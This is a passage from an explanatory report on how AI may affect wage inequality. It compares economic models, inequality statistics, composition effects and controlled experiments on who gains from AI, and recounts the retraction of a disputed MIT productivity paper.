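Whether AI simplifies work as much as the language models estimated is harder to establish, but job advertisements offer some support. In occupations that Althoff and Reichardt expected AI to simplify more, US postings used less specialized vocabulary after 2022, with no such trend before. This might partly reflect recruiters using AI to write the postings. Radiology also fits, though it is a single occupation. Between 2016 and 2024, employment of radiologists grew 23 percent, compared with an average of 10 percent across occupations, while their pay grew 30 percent, compared with an average of 37 percent.

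Most of the experimental support comes from studies in which an AI assistant helped novices more than experts. But if AI gets good enough to make a novice nearly as productive as an expert, employers may question whether they still need the novice.

### AI that assists and AI that works alone

Ide and Talamàs (2025) center their model on this question in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. In the model, people face problems of varying difficulty. Those with less knowledge do the routine work and take whatever they can't solve to more knowledgeable colleagues, whose time is scarce. An AI that only assists can answer the workers' questions, while one that works alone can also do the routine work.

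In one of Ide and Talamàs's numerical examples, the AI is more knowledgeable than 42.5 percent of people. Their wage formulas imply that the least knowledgeable person earns about 19 percent more than before AI if the AI can only assist, and about 25 percent less if it can also work alone. When it can work alone, the most knowledgeable person earns about 27 percent more, because AI workers are a low-cost way to put that person's knowledge to use. Roughly the top 39 percent of people gain in that case, and everyone else loses. This is a winner-take-all pattern, but the winning group is larger than the top fifth.

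The pattern changes again if the AI that works alone is more knowledgeable than 85 percent of people. The least knowledgeable people gain about 19 percent because they have cheap help with hard problems. The top 5 percent or so also gain. People between roughly the 63rd and 95th percentiles of knowledge, including most of the top fifth, lose because AI takes over the advisory work that made them valuable.

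These examples show which way pay moves, but their percentages aren't forecasts for the United States. They also assume there is always more work than people and machines can do. In an extension where computing power is so plentiful that this no longer holds, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. The most knowledgeable people also lose if the AI knows everything they know.

Althoff and Reichardt liken simplification to AI that only assists, so their optimism about inequality depends on people staying involved in the tasks that AI makes easier. Ide and Talamàs point out that the experiments in which novices gained the most were tests of AI assistants, so the results may not carry over to AI agents that do research or draft documents on their own. They also find that total output is higher when AI can work alone, which gives firms a reason to use it that way.

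Even the effect on workers' total income is uncertain. It always rises in the model above, but *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) models knowledge as having several dimensions. In that model, workers' total income falls when AI improves at things it does worse than people, and rises when AI improves at things it already does better. An AI that starts out worse at everything and improves gradually would therefore first reduce workers' total income and later increase it.

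### People who build AI and people who compete with it

In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) sort workers by their relationship to AI instead of by skill. Complementary workers, such as machine learning engineers, are needed to build AI and also have useful work elsewhere. Substitutable workers, such as translators and routine coders, do tasks that AI can do. A third group, which includes nurses, teachers and many managers, neither builds AI nor competes with it.

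An employer can replace a substitutable worker with AI, so that worker's wage can't stay above the price of AI that does the same work. As AI gets more productive, its price falls, and the wage falls with it. Complementary workers' pay rises faster than the economy grows because AI companies and other employers compete for them. The third group's pay grows as fast as the economy.

Jackson and Kanik illustrate this with three equally large groups of workers who start on equal pay. They assume that AI companies split their costs evenly between complementary and substitutable workers. Their equations imply the following changes from when employers start using AI to when it has replaced all substitutable workers outside the AI industry.

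| | Change over the transition |
|---|---|
| Total output | +10% |
| Complementary workers' pay | +65% |
| Pay of workers who neither build nor compete with AI | +10% |
| Substitutable workers' pay | −45% |

After that, all three groups' pay grows with the economy, but the gaps between them remain. If AI companies had no use for substitutable workers, those workers' pay would keep falling.

If some translators retrain as AI engineers, the ratio between the two groups' pay stays the same during the transition because two effects cancel out. The larger supply of engineers lowers engineers' pay, but it also makes AI cheaper to build, which lowers the pay of the remaining translators. The people who retrain still gain, since they move to the better-paid group.

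Under these assumptions, an AI monopoly would reduce wage inequality because it would charge more for AI, which slows adoption and protects workers whom AI could replace. But total output would be lower, and some of the gains would go to the monopolist as profit.

The model partly supports the thesis that AI will enrich only the top fifth, since one group's pay rises sharply while another's falls in absolute terms. But nurses and teachers gain, and many of them are outside the top fifth. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI simplifies jobs, so a translator who loses work to AI in the model can't use AI to move into a job that was previously too difficult.

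### Where displaced workers can go

The models of Jackson and Kanik and of Althoff and Reichardt both let workers move to other work, so their wage predictions depend heavily on how good the alternatives are. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, finds that the easiest jobs to move to are often exposed to the same technology. For example, a data analyst could most easily become a financial analyst or a market researcher, but AI affects those jobs about as much as data analysis.

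Fan mapped 306 US occupations by their cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills, then used the effects of automation between 1980 and 2010 to estimate how readily workers move between them. A standard model that treats all moves as equally easy gives an elasticity of 3.12, meaning that a 1 percent rise in an occupation's relative pay attracts about 3 percent more workers. Once Fan accounted for how much skills differ between occupations, the elasticity was 1.10 for moves between occupations that use different kinds of skill, 4.8 for moves among cognitive occupations and 2.1 for moves among manual ones.

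For every 10 percent fall in demand for an occupation's workers, their wages fall by 2 to 5 percent, and the rest of the adjustment comes from workers leaving the occupation. Changing occupation recovers only about 20 percent of the wages that workers lose to automation, compared with 30 percent in the standard model.

The 20 percent figure comes from older automation, which mostly affected manual work. Cognitive skills transfer more easily, so office workers who lose out to AI may do somewhat better. But they would have less time to adjust if AI spreads faster than industrial robots did. When Fan simulated AI reaching the scale of past automation by 2030, changes in employment initially absorbed less than a third of the shock, and wages fell sharply.

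Fan's estimates seriously challenge forecasts in which displaced workers move smoothly into better jobs. But they model AI as a drop in demand for workers, and leave out the possibility that it makes it easier for workers to enter new occupations. If AI could teach a data analyst enough to become a competent engineer, the distance between those two occupations would shrink, and past moves between them would be a poor guide to future ones.

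### The models compared

The models differ mainly in whether AI helps less skilled people do a task or does the task without them.

| Model | Assumption that drives the result | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autor and Thompson, easy tasks automated | The remaining work takes more expertise | Experts who stay in the occupation | People who no longer qualify |
| Autor and Thompson, expert tasks automated | The remaining work takes less expertise | People who can now enter the occupation | Experts already in it |
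| Althoff and Reichardt, free adoption | AI lowers skill requirements, and everyone finds work at a competitive wage | Most workers, the lowest-paid most | Few; pay at the very top barely changes |
| Althoff and Reichardt, costly adoption | Using AI costs about a quarter of a worker's output | Lower-paid workers | Probably many higher-paid workers |
| Ide and Talamàs, AI only assists | AI answers questions but can't do the work itself | The least knowledgeable most | Some more knowledgeable workers |
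| Ide and Talamàs, basic AI works alone | AI competes for routine work | The most knowledgeable | The least knowledgeable, unless AI is good enough to help them |
| Ide and Talamàs, advanced AI works alone | AI also competes with human advisers | The least and the most knowledgeable | People whose knowledge is close to AI's |
| Jackson and Kanik | AI replaces some workers and needs others to build it | AI builders most; workers AI can't replace | Workers AI can replace, during the transition |
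| Fan | AI reduces demand in neighboring occupations at the same time | Workers in less affected occupations, relative to the rest | Workers whose nearest alternatives are also exposed |

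## Which statistics tell the two patterns apart

The task-based models make different predictions about who gains, and pay data could settle some of those differences. But several common statistics have the same value even when very different people have gained. An invented economy of 100 workers shows which statistics have this problem.

Each fifth of this economy has 20 workers. For simplicity, everyone in the lowest fifth earns $20,000, everyone in the second earns $35,000, everyone in the third earns $50,000 and everyone in the fourth earns $75,000. The top fifth averages $170,000, with 15 people earning $120,000, four earning $250,000 and one earning $600,000. Total pay is $7 million.

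Total pay then grows by $700,000, or 10 percent after inflation. In case A, everyone gets a 10 percent raise, so the gains are broad-based. In case B, the bottom four fifths take a 5 percent pay cut and everyone in the top fifth gets 25.9 percent more, as in the top-20-percent thesis. In case C, the best-paid worker gets the whole $700,000 and nobody else's pay changes.

| | Start | Case A | Case B | Case C |
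|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pay, all workers ($000) | 70 | 77 | 77 | 77 |
| Pay growth, each of the lower four fifths | | +10% | −5% | 0% |
| Pay growth, top fifth | | +10% | +25.9% | +20.6% |
| Top fifth's share of pay | 48.6% | 48.6% | 55.6% | 53.2% |
| Top 1 percent's share | 8.6% | 8.6% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Share of the next 19 percent | 40.0% | 40.0% | 45.8% | 36.4% |
| P90/P50 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

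Average pay doesn't distinguish the two patterns, because it rises 10 percent in every case. The top fifth's share is more useful, but it stays at 48.6 percent in case A even though everyone is better off, and it would also stay there if everyone's pay fell 10 percent. Economists want inequality measures to work this way. IZA World of Labor's *Measuring income inequality* lists this as the relative income principle, which holds that inequality doesn't change if all incomes change in the same proportion.

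The share also makes cases B and C look alike, at 55.6 and 53.2 percent, although 19 of the 20 people in the top fifth gained nothing in case C. Growth by fifth has the same weakness, because the top fifth's 20.6 percent in case C is an average of one very large raise and 19 zeros. The Gini coefficient and the Palma ratio also fail to separate the two cases clearly. The Gini rises from 0.412 to 0.471 in case B and 0.465 in case C. The Palma ratio, which divides the income of the top 10 percent by that of the bottom 40 percent, rises from 2.0 to about 2.6 in both.

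P90/P50 has a different flaw, which is that it can't distinguish case C from case A. It compares the worker at the 90th percentile, who starts on $120,000, with the median worker, who starts on $50,000. Neither gets a raise in case C, so the ratio stays at 2.4, the same as in case A. Percentile ratios leave out all pay above the higher percentile, which is where a winner-take-all pattern would appear.

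Splitting the top fifth into the top 1 percent and the next 19 percent solves most of this problem. The top 1 percent's share nearly doubles in case C but barely moves in case B, while the next 19 percent's share rises in case B and falls in case C. Reeves and Quiggin disagreed about this split. The next 19 percent's share needs to be read alongside growth in real pay, because in case C it falls without any of those 19 people taking a pay cut.

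Household data add a further complication because, as IZA World of Labor points out, gaps between households widen if well-educated men and women increasingly marry each other, even when gaps between individual workers stay the same.

### When low-paid workers lose their jobs

Most pay statistics cover only people who have a job, so average pay can rise when low-paid workers lose theirs. Economists call this a composition effect. Suppose that, in the original economy, 10 of the 20 lowest-paid workers lose their jobs and nobody gets a raise. Total pay drops to $6.8 million, but only 90 people share it, so average pay rises from $70,000 to about $75,600, or 8 percent.

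Growth by fifth is even more misleading, because the remaining 90 workers form new fifths of 18 people each, and the lowest now includes eight people who earn $35,000.

| Fifth | Average pay before ($000) | After, workers with jobs only | After, counting lost jobs as zero pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20 | 26.7 (+33%) | 10 (−50%) |
| Second | 35 | 40.0 (+14%) | 35 (0%) |
| Middle | 50 | 55.6 (+11%) | 50 (0%) |
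| Fourth | 75 | 80.0 (+7%) | 75 (0%) |
| Top | 170 | 175.6 (+3%) | 170 (0%) |

Layoffs among the poorest workers make every fifth appear to gain, the lowest most of all, and reduce the top fifth's share from 48.6 to 46.5 percent. The result looks like broad-based growth with shrinking gaps.

Something similar happened in the United States in April 2020, when the pandemic closed restaurants and shops. The economy lost 21 million jobs that month. Average hourly earnings were about 8 percent higher than a year before, the fastest growth since the series began in 2006 (Rouse and Gimbel 2021, *The Pandemic's Effect on Measured Wage Growth*). Berman (2020), in *The Distributional Short-Term Impact of the COVID-19 Crisis on Wages*, calculated that average weekly pay among people who still had private-sector jobs rose 5 percent between mid-March and mid-April. When he included people who had lost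 their jobs, counting their pay as zero, the average fell 11 percent. By that measure, pay fell 26 percent for workers who started in the lowest fifth and about 10 percent for the rest.

Researchers can also account for composition by holding the mix of jobs constant or by matching the same people a year apart. The Employment Cost Index, which keeps the weight of each industry and occupation fixed, showed wage growth slowing from 3 to 2.8 percent during 2020. In *Pandemic pushed the U.S. into recession … and hourly wages rose?*, Howard, Rich and Tracy matched people in a household survey and found that composition explained 5.3 percentage points of a 7-point jump in hourly earnings growth. People who lost their jobs had been earning an average of $18.18 an hour, compared with $23.46 for those who kept them.

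Changes in who is working normally slow average wage growth, because new workers tend to start on low pay and retiring workers tend to leave on high pay. Howard and colleagues found that this lowered average wage growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year before the pandemic. If AI led companies to hire fewer beginners, part of this effect would disappear, and average pay would grow faster without anyone getting a bigger raise.

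Changes in the mix of workers may already be affecting US pay figures. Davis reports in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* that average weekly pay in computer systems design rose 16.7 percent after the fall of 2022, compared with 7.5 percent nationally, while the sector's employment fell 5 percent. Davis suggests that AI replaces beginners and makes experienced workers more valuable. The loss of lower-paid workers could explain some of the sector's faster pay growth, but probably only a small part. If the 5 percent who left had all earned half the sector's average, their departure would have raised average pay by only 2.6 percent. The effect would be larger if companies also replaced junior positions with senior ones.

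None of the three corrections works perfectly for AI. Holding the mix of occupations fixed doesn't correct for a shift from junior to senior workers within an occupation. Matching the same people a year apart measures raises only for those who worked in both years. Counting lost jobs as zero pay misses graduates who were never hired, since they had no pay to lose. That last gap is serious because Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, found that the relative decline in young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations came mainly from reduced hiring.

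### Gaps between and within occupations

Many studies of AI compare average pay across occupations. To see how much they can miss, it helps to divide inequality into two parts. Economists usually do this with the variance of log pay, because on a log scale the gap between $20,000 and $40,000 counts the same as the gap between $100,000 and $200,000. If *y* is a worker's log pay, then

Var(*y*) = Var(average *y* in the worker's occupation) + Var(worker's distance from that average)

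The first term is between-occupation inequality and the second is within-occupation inequality.

Suppose each fifth of the invented economy is a single occupation. From lowest to highest paid, the occupations are cleaners, cashiers, clerks, teachers and lawyers.

| Variance of log pay | Start | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between occupations | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.599 | 0.484 |
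| Within occupations | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.064 |
| Total | 0.504 | 0.504 | 0.636 | 0.548 |

In case B, the pay gap between lawyers as a group and everyone else widens, so the entire increase in the variance of logs is between occupations. In case C, the gap between one lawyer and the other 19 widens, and 62 percent of the increase is within occupations. The variance rises less in case C because logs shrink differences at the very top. It is therefore a poor measure for detecting a tiny group of winners, although its between-occupation and within-occupation parts help to locate them.

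Occupation averages can't show the second part. In case C, lawyers' average pay rises from $170,000 to $205,000, but the median lawyer still earns $120,000. If the star had instead taken $10,000 from each of the other 19, the average would have stayed at $170,000, even though 15 of the 20 lawyers would have lost 8 percent of their pay.

Percentiles within each occupation are an improvement, but they too can stay the same when a single star gets a raise. Among these 20 lawyers, the ratio of 90th- to 10th-percentile pay, which Chen and Meng used, is 2.1 both before and after the star's raise.

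The within-occupation part is large. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, used more than 250 detailed occupations along with age, race, region and marital status to explain differences in men's wages, but between 56 and 63 percent of the variance remained unexplained (*Wage variance for men 1979–2007*). Averages by education also miss much of the recent growth in inequality. *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* (Katz 2025) estimates that rising returns to education explain 75 percent of the growth in US wage inequality from 1980 to 2000, but only 33 percent of the growth since.

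However, a rise in within-occupation inequality doesn't prove that stars are taking over. The Indeed Hiring Lab lists several other reasons for wide pay ranges, including commissions that vary from year to year and occupations that combine different jobs. Dermatologists and general practitioners, for example, both count as physicians.

Employers are another source of pay gaps within an occupation. Roh and Wilmers (2026), in *Declining Inequality and Persistent Inequality Structures*, give the example of Costco, which pays cashiers around 50 percent more than Dollar Tree does. They model log pay as a workplace premium plus an occupation premium plus a remainder, which splits the variance into four parts:

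Var(*y*) = Var(workplace premium) + Var(occupation premium) + 2 × Cov(workplace premium, occupation premium) + Var(remainder)

AI could increase each of these parts in a different way. If AI raises lawyers' pay everywhere relative to clerks', the variance of occupation premiums grows. If the firms with the best AI pay all their staff more, the variance of workplace premiums grows. The covariance grows if people in well-paid occupations increasingly work at well-paying firms, a pattern Wilmers and Aeppli found earlier. The remainder grows if top performers' pay rises faster than that of colleagues in the same job.

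Roh and Wilmers show that these parts move separately. Wage inequality in the United States has fallen since 2015, mostly because occupation premiums converged, while inequality among people doing the same job at the same workplace hardly changed. But their data don't identify individual workers, so if a firm pays more because it hires more capable lawyers, the model attributes the difference to the workplace.

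### The same fifth or the same people

Growth by fifth compares the people in the lowest fifth this year with those who were in it before, even if they are different people. Standard inequality measures are designed to exclude this turnover, so none of the measures above would change if two workers swapped salaries.

When a study follows individuals, a single swap between fifths can reverse which group seems to have gained more. Take case B, in which the lower four fifths lose 5 percent. Suppose one worker has climbed from the lowest fifth to the top fifth, going from $20,000 to about $151,000, while someone who earned $120,000 has dropped to $19,000. The swap doesn't change pay in each fifth. But the 20 people who started in the lowest fifth have gained 28 percent on average, and those who started in the top fifth have gained 22 percent. The poor seem to have done better than the rich, although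 19 of the 20 people who started at the bottom took a pay cut. Studies that follow individuals therefore need medians, or counts of how many gained and lost, as well as averages.

This reversal is common in real data. *Mobility and Inequality in US Growth, 1968–2018* (Berman and Bourguignon, 2020) compared both kinds of growth over 50 years. Pay at the top generally grew faster than pay at the bottom. But among the same workers followed over time, those who started out poor usually gained at least as much, in percentage terms, as those who started out rich.

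Part of the reason is arithmetic. Let σ be the spread (standard deviation) of log pay at the start, σ′ the spread at the end, and ρ the correlation between people's log pay at the two dates. If log pay follows a bell curve, people who start with higher pay gain faster only when ρσ′ is larger than σ. With a correlation of 0.8, the spread would have to grow by more than 25 percent, but in case B it grows by only 12 percent. So even if the top-20-percent thesis were true, a study that follows people could miss the pattern because of ordinary movement up and down the pay scale.

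Survey mistakes add to the problem. If a survey records someone's pay as too low in the first year, that person starts in too low a fifth and then appears to get a large raise. Young people starting their careers also tend to have low pay that soon rises. Berman and Bourguignon reduce these effects by averaging pay over several years and looking only at full-time workers aged 35 to 40. This makes the advantage of starting out poor much smaller.

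The right comparison depends on the claim. Comparing fifths is enough to test whether society is becoming more unequal. To test whether people now outside the top fifth will become poorer, researchers have to follow those same people, including those who lose their jobs. The best test is probably whether people who start in the lower four fifths do worse than people in the same position did before AI.

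### What a comparison group adds

Interest rates, minimum wages and the aftermath of the pandemic also changed pay after 2022, so data on who gained can't show whether AI was responsible. Difference-in-differences removes influences that affect everyone equally by comparing the change in a group affected by AI with the change in a less affected one.

If pay rises over three years by 4 percent in occupations highly exposed to AI and by 10 percent in less exposed ones, the estimated effect of AI is −6 percentage points. That estimate is right only if pay in both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. If pay in the exposed occupations had already been falling behind by one point a year, three of those six points would have appeared anyway.

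An estimate of how pay changed in exposed occupations relative to others can't by itself rule out broad-based gains, so it has to be combined with data on real pay growth. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) estimates that by 2025, median hourly pay had fallen 4.9 percent in highly exposed US occupations relative to barely exposed ones. Real pay in the highly exposed occupations would have fallen 4.9 percent if it had stayed flat in the barely exposed ones, but would have risen almost 1 percent if it had risen 6 percent there.

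AI can also affect the comparison group. Office workers who lose their jobs may look for work in less exposed occupations and push down pay there. Both groups then do worse, so the difference between them understates the harm. If AI makes services cheaper, everyone's real pay rises, and that benefit drops out of the comparison. *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (2025) shows that researchers who know the direction of such spillovers can treat their estimate as an upper or lower bound. With AI, two spillovers may bias the estimate in opposite directions, so the direction of the error can be unclear.

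Controlling for other factors can also remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower in June 2026 than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires. Something other than AI may have hurt educated beginners, or AI may be good at what formal education teaches, in which case the control removes part of AI's own effect. The researchers describe their results as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused, partly because some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT.

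Studies can instead compare people who use AI with people who don't. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked Danish surveys of chatbot adoption to official pay records and found essentially no effect on earnings or hours. This approach measures use directly, but people and companies choose whether to adopt AI, and earnings or hours may already have been changing differently for those that do. An average effect of zero can also hide gains and losses that cancel out, as when the star lawyer took $10,000 from each colleague. To test for a winner-take-all pattern, a study needs to estimate effects on high, middle and low pay separately.

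### What each claim predicts

These pay statistics exclude profits. Suppose the invented economy also generates $3 million in profits, so labor's share of its $10 million income is 70 percent. If profits rise by $700,000 and pay stays flat, every pay statistic in the first table stays at its starting value, but the labor share falls to 65.4 percent.

| Claim | Result it predicts | Result that would count against it |
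|---|---|---|
| Gains are broad-based | Real pay rises in most fifths, even when lost jobs count as zero pay | Real pay is flat or falling in most fifths |
| The top fifth pulls ahead as a group | The top fifth's share rises, and so does the share of the 19 percent just below the top 1 percent | Only the top 1 percent's share rises |
| The other four fifths lose | Real pay falls in each of the lower four fifths | Real pay rises in some of them after correcting for composition |
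| A tiny group takes the gains | The top 1 percent's share rises, and most other people's real pay is flat or falling; P90/P50 may not move | The next 19 percent gain as fast as the top 1 percent |
| Stars win within occupations | Within-occupation inequality rises, and average pay grows faster than median pay | The whole increase is between occupations |
| Staff at leading firms win | Workplace premiums spread out, or well-paid occupations cluster at well-paying firms | Pay gaps between workplaces stay the same or shrink |
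| People who are already well paid win | People who start in the top fifth do better, relative to others, than such people did before AI | People who start lower do as well as before AI, or better |
| Owners of capital win | The labor share falls, whatever happens to pay gaps | The labor share holds steady or rises |
| AI is the cause | The change is larger among exposed workers than among similar, less exposed ones, and starts after AI arrives | Both groups change equally, or the gap was already growing at the same rate |

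## Controlled experiments on who gains from using AI

Forecasts that AI will narrow pay gaps rely heavily on studies in which AI helped weaker workers the most. In a typical study, researchers give an AI tool to randomly chosen participants, withhold it from the rest and compare their work. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so any later difference comes from the tool or from chance. But most of these studies measure productivity, and very few measure income.

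### The early studies

The best-known early study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), followed 5,172 customer support agents at a large business software company. The study wasn't randomized, but the company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

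Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by 30 percent, and those with two months in the job did as well as unassisted agents with more than six. The most skilled agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little. (Articles that give 14 and 34 percent are quoting an earlier draft.)

Weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones, so the assistant seems to have passed on the best agents' habits. Agents who had been using the assistant also learned from it, since they still did better during software outages than before they had it.

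A staggered rollout is weaker evidence than random assignment. If managers gave the assistant first to teams that were already improving, that improvement would look like an effect of AI. But two randomized experiments from the same period found effects in the same direction.

For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals in early 2023 and gave each two writing tasks, such as a press release or a delicate email. A random half could use ChatGPT for the second task. That group took 40 percent less time than the others, and the quality of their work was 18 percent higher. With ChatGPT, people who had done badly on the first task got better grades and finished sooner, while people who had done well only finished sooner. The correlation between a person's two grades was 0.14 in the ChatGPT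 group and 0.41 in the other group.

Participants who used ChatGPT added very little to what it wrote. A third of them reported submitting its first answer unedited, and most of those who edited spent two minutes or less doing so. The group's grades were no higher than those evaluators gave to raw ChatGPT output. The gap in grades between strong and weak writers narrowed largely because both were submitting ChatGPT's writing.

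Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers, mostly from India and Pakistan, to write a simple web server (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*). A random 45 could use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. Among the 70 people who finished, those with Copilot averaged 71 minutes and the others 161. Copilot saved about eight minutes less for each extra year of experience, but with so few people this could be chance (*p* = 0.06). Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot.

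Larger experiments have since also found that weaker or less experienced workers gain more from AI. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* cites one with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that AI could do well, it improved the work of weaker consultants by about 43 percent and that of the top half by 17 percent. In three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, an AI coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26 percent, and less experienced developers gained more.

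### When stronger performers gained more

Roldán-Monés (2024), in *When GenAI increases inequality*, found the opposite in a debating contest for 142 students at two Spanish universities in spring 2023. After a first round without AI, a randomly chosen half of the students received 20 minutes of training and could use ChatGPT to prepare for the remaining debates. Judges unaware of the experiment scored recordings of the debates out of 50.

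On average, ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference to students' scores. But among students with merit scholarships, those with ChatGPT scored 33.75 points and those without it scored 30.2, a gap of 12 percent. Among the other students, the gap was 1.5 percent and could easily have been chance. ChatGPT helped the scholarship holders with their evidence, rhetoric and rebuttals, but only helped the other students state their position more clearly.

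The 12 percent figure comes from only about 21 scholarship students out of 142, about nine of whom were in the ChatGPT group. Roldán-Monés also divided the students by their first-round scores, which gives much larger groups. Only the top half gained from ChatGPT, although the paper reports their gain as 5.2 percent in one place and 2.36 points, or about 8 percent, in another.

A study of small businesses in Kenya is more relevant to income, because it measured revenue and profit. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 640 business owners an AI adviser and followed them for five months. The published version found no clear effect on the average business. But the adviser made owners whose businesses had been doing badly do nearly 10 percent worse, and it may have made those who had been doing well do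 over 15 percent better. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they put into practice.

Results for programmers also conflict. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* also describes a study of more than 160,000 developers in which, unlike in the field experiments, the gains went mostly to experienced ones. The study was observational, so the experienced developers who used AI may have differed from others in ways the researchers couldn't see. But it covers ordinary work, where people have to decide for themselves what to use AI for.

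### Prediction and judgment

*Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) offers an explanation for these conflicting results. It divides a decision into prediction (working out how likely each outcome is) and judgment (deciding how much each outcome matters). AI supplies prediction, so it narrows the gap between workers who differ mainly in how well they predict, for example by showing a new support agent which fix will probably work. The gap widens when workers differ mainly in judgment, because those with good judgment are better at recognizing which of the AI's suggestions are worth following.

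Suppose an AI adviser gives two shop owners the same pair of ideas, one that would add $100 to monthly profit and one that would reduce it by $100. An owner who picks the good idea 75 percent of the time gains $50 on average. An owner who picks it 40 percent of the time loses $20 on average and would have been better off without the adviser.

This fits the Kenyan results, but perhaps for a different reason than the one Agrawal and colleagues give. The owners presumably all wanted more profit, so they probably agreed about which outcomes mattered. The successful ones may have been better at predicting which advice would work in their own shops, which the AI knew little about. If so, their advantage could shrink once AI has access to a shop's sales records. An advantage in judgment, as Agrawal and colleagues define it, would last longer.

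Roldán-Monés's simpler explanation is that AI helps weaker performers most when they can copy its answer. A support agent can paste in a suggested reply, but a debater has to respond to an opponent on the spot. Managing and negotiating are more like debating. If this explanation is right, AI may narrow gaps between workers in routine office work while widening them in some of the best-paid jobs.

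Agrawal and colleagues also misreport the debating result as a 12 percent increase in stronger debaters' likelihood of winning. The 12 percent refers to points. The effect on scholarship holders' chances of winning was not statistically significant once Roldán-Monés controlled for students' other characteristics.

### The paper that MIT disavowed

For a few months, the most striking evidence that AI favors top experts was "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation", a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It described a large US company that had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing new materials. The paper claimed that the tool increased discoveries by 44 percent overall and raised the productivity of the top tenth of scientists by 81 percent, according to *A widely shared AI productivity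 paper was retracted*, a post by a physicist in computational materials science. Someone cited the paper in testimony to Congress in November 2024, the month it appeared online.

Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, that the computer scientist Charles Elkan wrote to Daron Acemoglu and David Autor in January 2025. The two MIT economists had championed the research, but Elkan doubted that a company with such a valuable tool would keep quiet about it. He knew of only two US materials companies with that many scientists, Corning and 3M. Both later told the Journal that they hadn't run the experiment or shared data with Toner-Rodgers.

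Corning also filed a complaint about the web address corningresearch.com, which Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered. An early draft of the paper listed 421 teams of scientists, but a draft from five months later listed 221. Toner-Rodgers told other students that he had faked a data-use agreement but that the data were real.

In May 2025, MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) said the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The preprint server arXiv then removed the paper, according to an editor's note on The Atlantic's *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025). Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's article had also cited the paper, and the magazine deleted the references in June.

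The paper should therefore not count as evidence for either side. Without it, the case that AI helps the best performers most is weaker and depends on smaller experiments and non-randomized studies. Articles from late 2024 and early 2025 that make this case may still rely on the paper.

### Newer models and a wider range of people

Even the sound early experiments have limited relevance to the top-20-percent thesis, because most of them compared people in the same well-paid occupation. A below-average consultant at Boston Consulting Group is probably already in the top fifth, so helping that consultant catch up with colleagues would reduce inequality within the occupation but do nothing for the other four fifths. Manning (2024), in *AI's impact on income inequality in the US*, notes that customer support agents, who earn around the 20th percentile of US incomes, are the exception.

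*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* compares people who differ more. Guillermo Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 in late 2025. The less educated group had finished high school but completed less than half of any further degree. Everyone received an email from an imaginary boss about a struggling business, such as a cafeteria, and had to read a short report, find the cause of the problem and propose a solution. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

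Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. AI raised the less educated group's scores by 1.24 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.83, which narrowed the gap by about three quarters, to 0.14.

In this experiment, less educated people with AI easily outscored more educated people without it, so unequal use could widen the gap between the two groups. If only the more educated group had used AI, they would have been ahead by about 1.4 standard deviations, or two and a half times the original gap. In the survey Barr cited, Americans with graduate degrees were four times as likely to have used AI in the previous month as those with a high school education or less.

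The participants then answered questions about the same business problem without AI. People who had used it did no worse than those who hadn't, and less educated users did slightly better (by 0.17 standard deviations). But the more educated group was again ahead of the less educated group, by 0.20 standard deviations. Among heavy AI users, those who spent little time on the original task had scored as well on it as those who spent longer, but they did much worse on these questions. Participants chose how to work, so this comparison doesn't prove that spending more time helped them learn.

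If some people learn from AI while others only copy from it, the gap in skill could grow even as the gap in output shrinks. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models this possibility. In the model, AI makes people more productive at any given level of skill but also changes how much skill they build up. Under some conditions, the workforce eventually splits into high-skill and low-skill groups.

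Newer workplace studies mostly match the early ones. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment with customer service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba, all with less than a year in the job. The fifth of agents with the lowest earlier customer ratings used AI in 39 percent of cases and their ratings rose, while the top fifth used it in 18 percent and their ratings slipped. A review, *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), reports that AI note-taking saves time mainly for doctors who were slow at paperwork. Those doctors aren't necessarily less capable or lower paid, so narrowing the gap in paperwork time may not affect pay.

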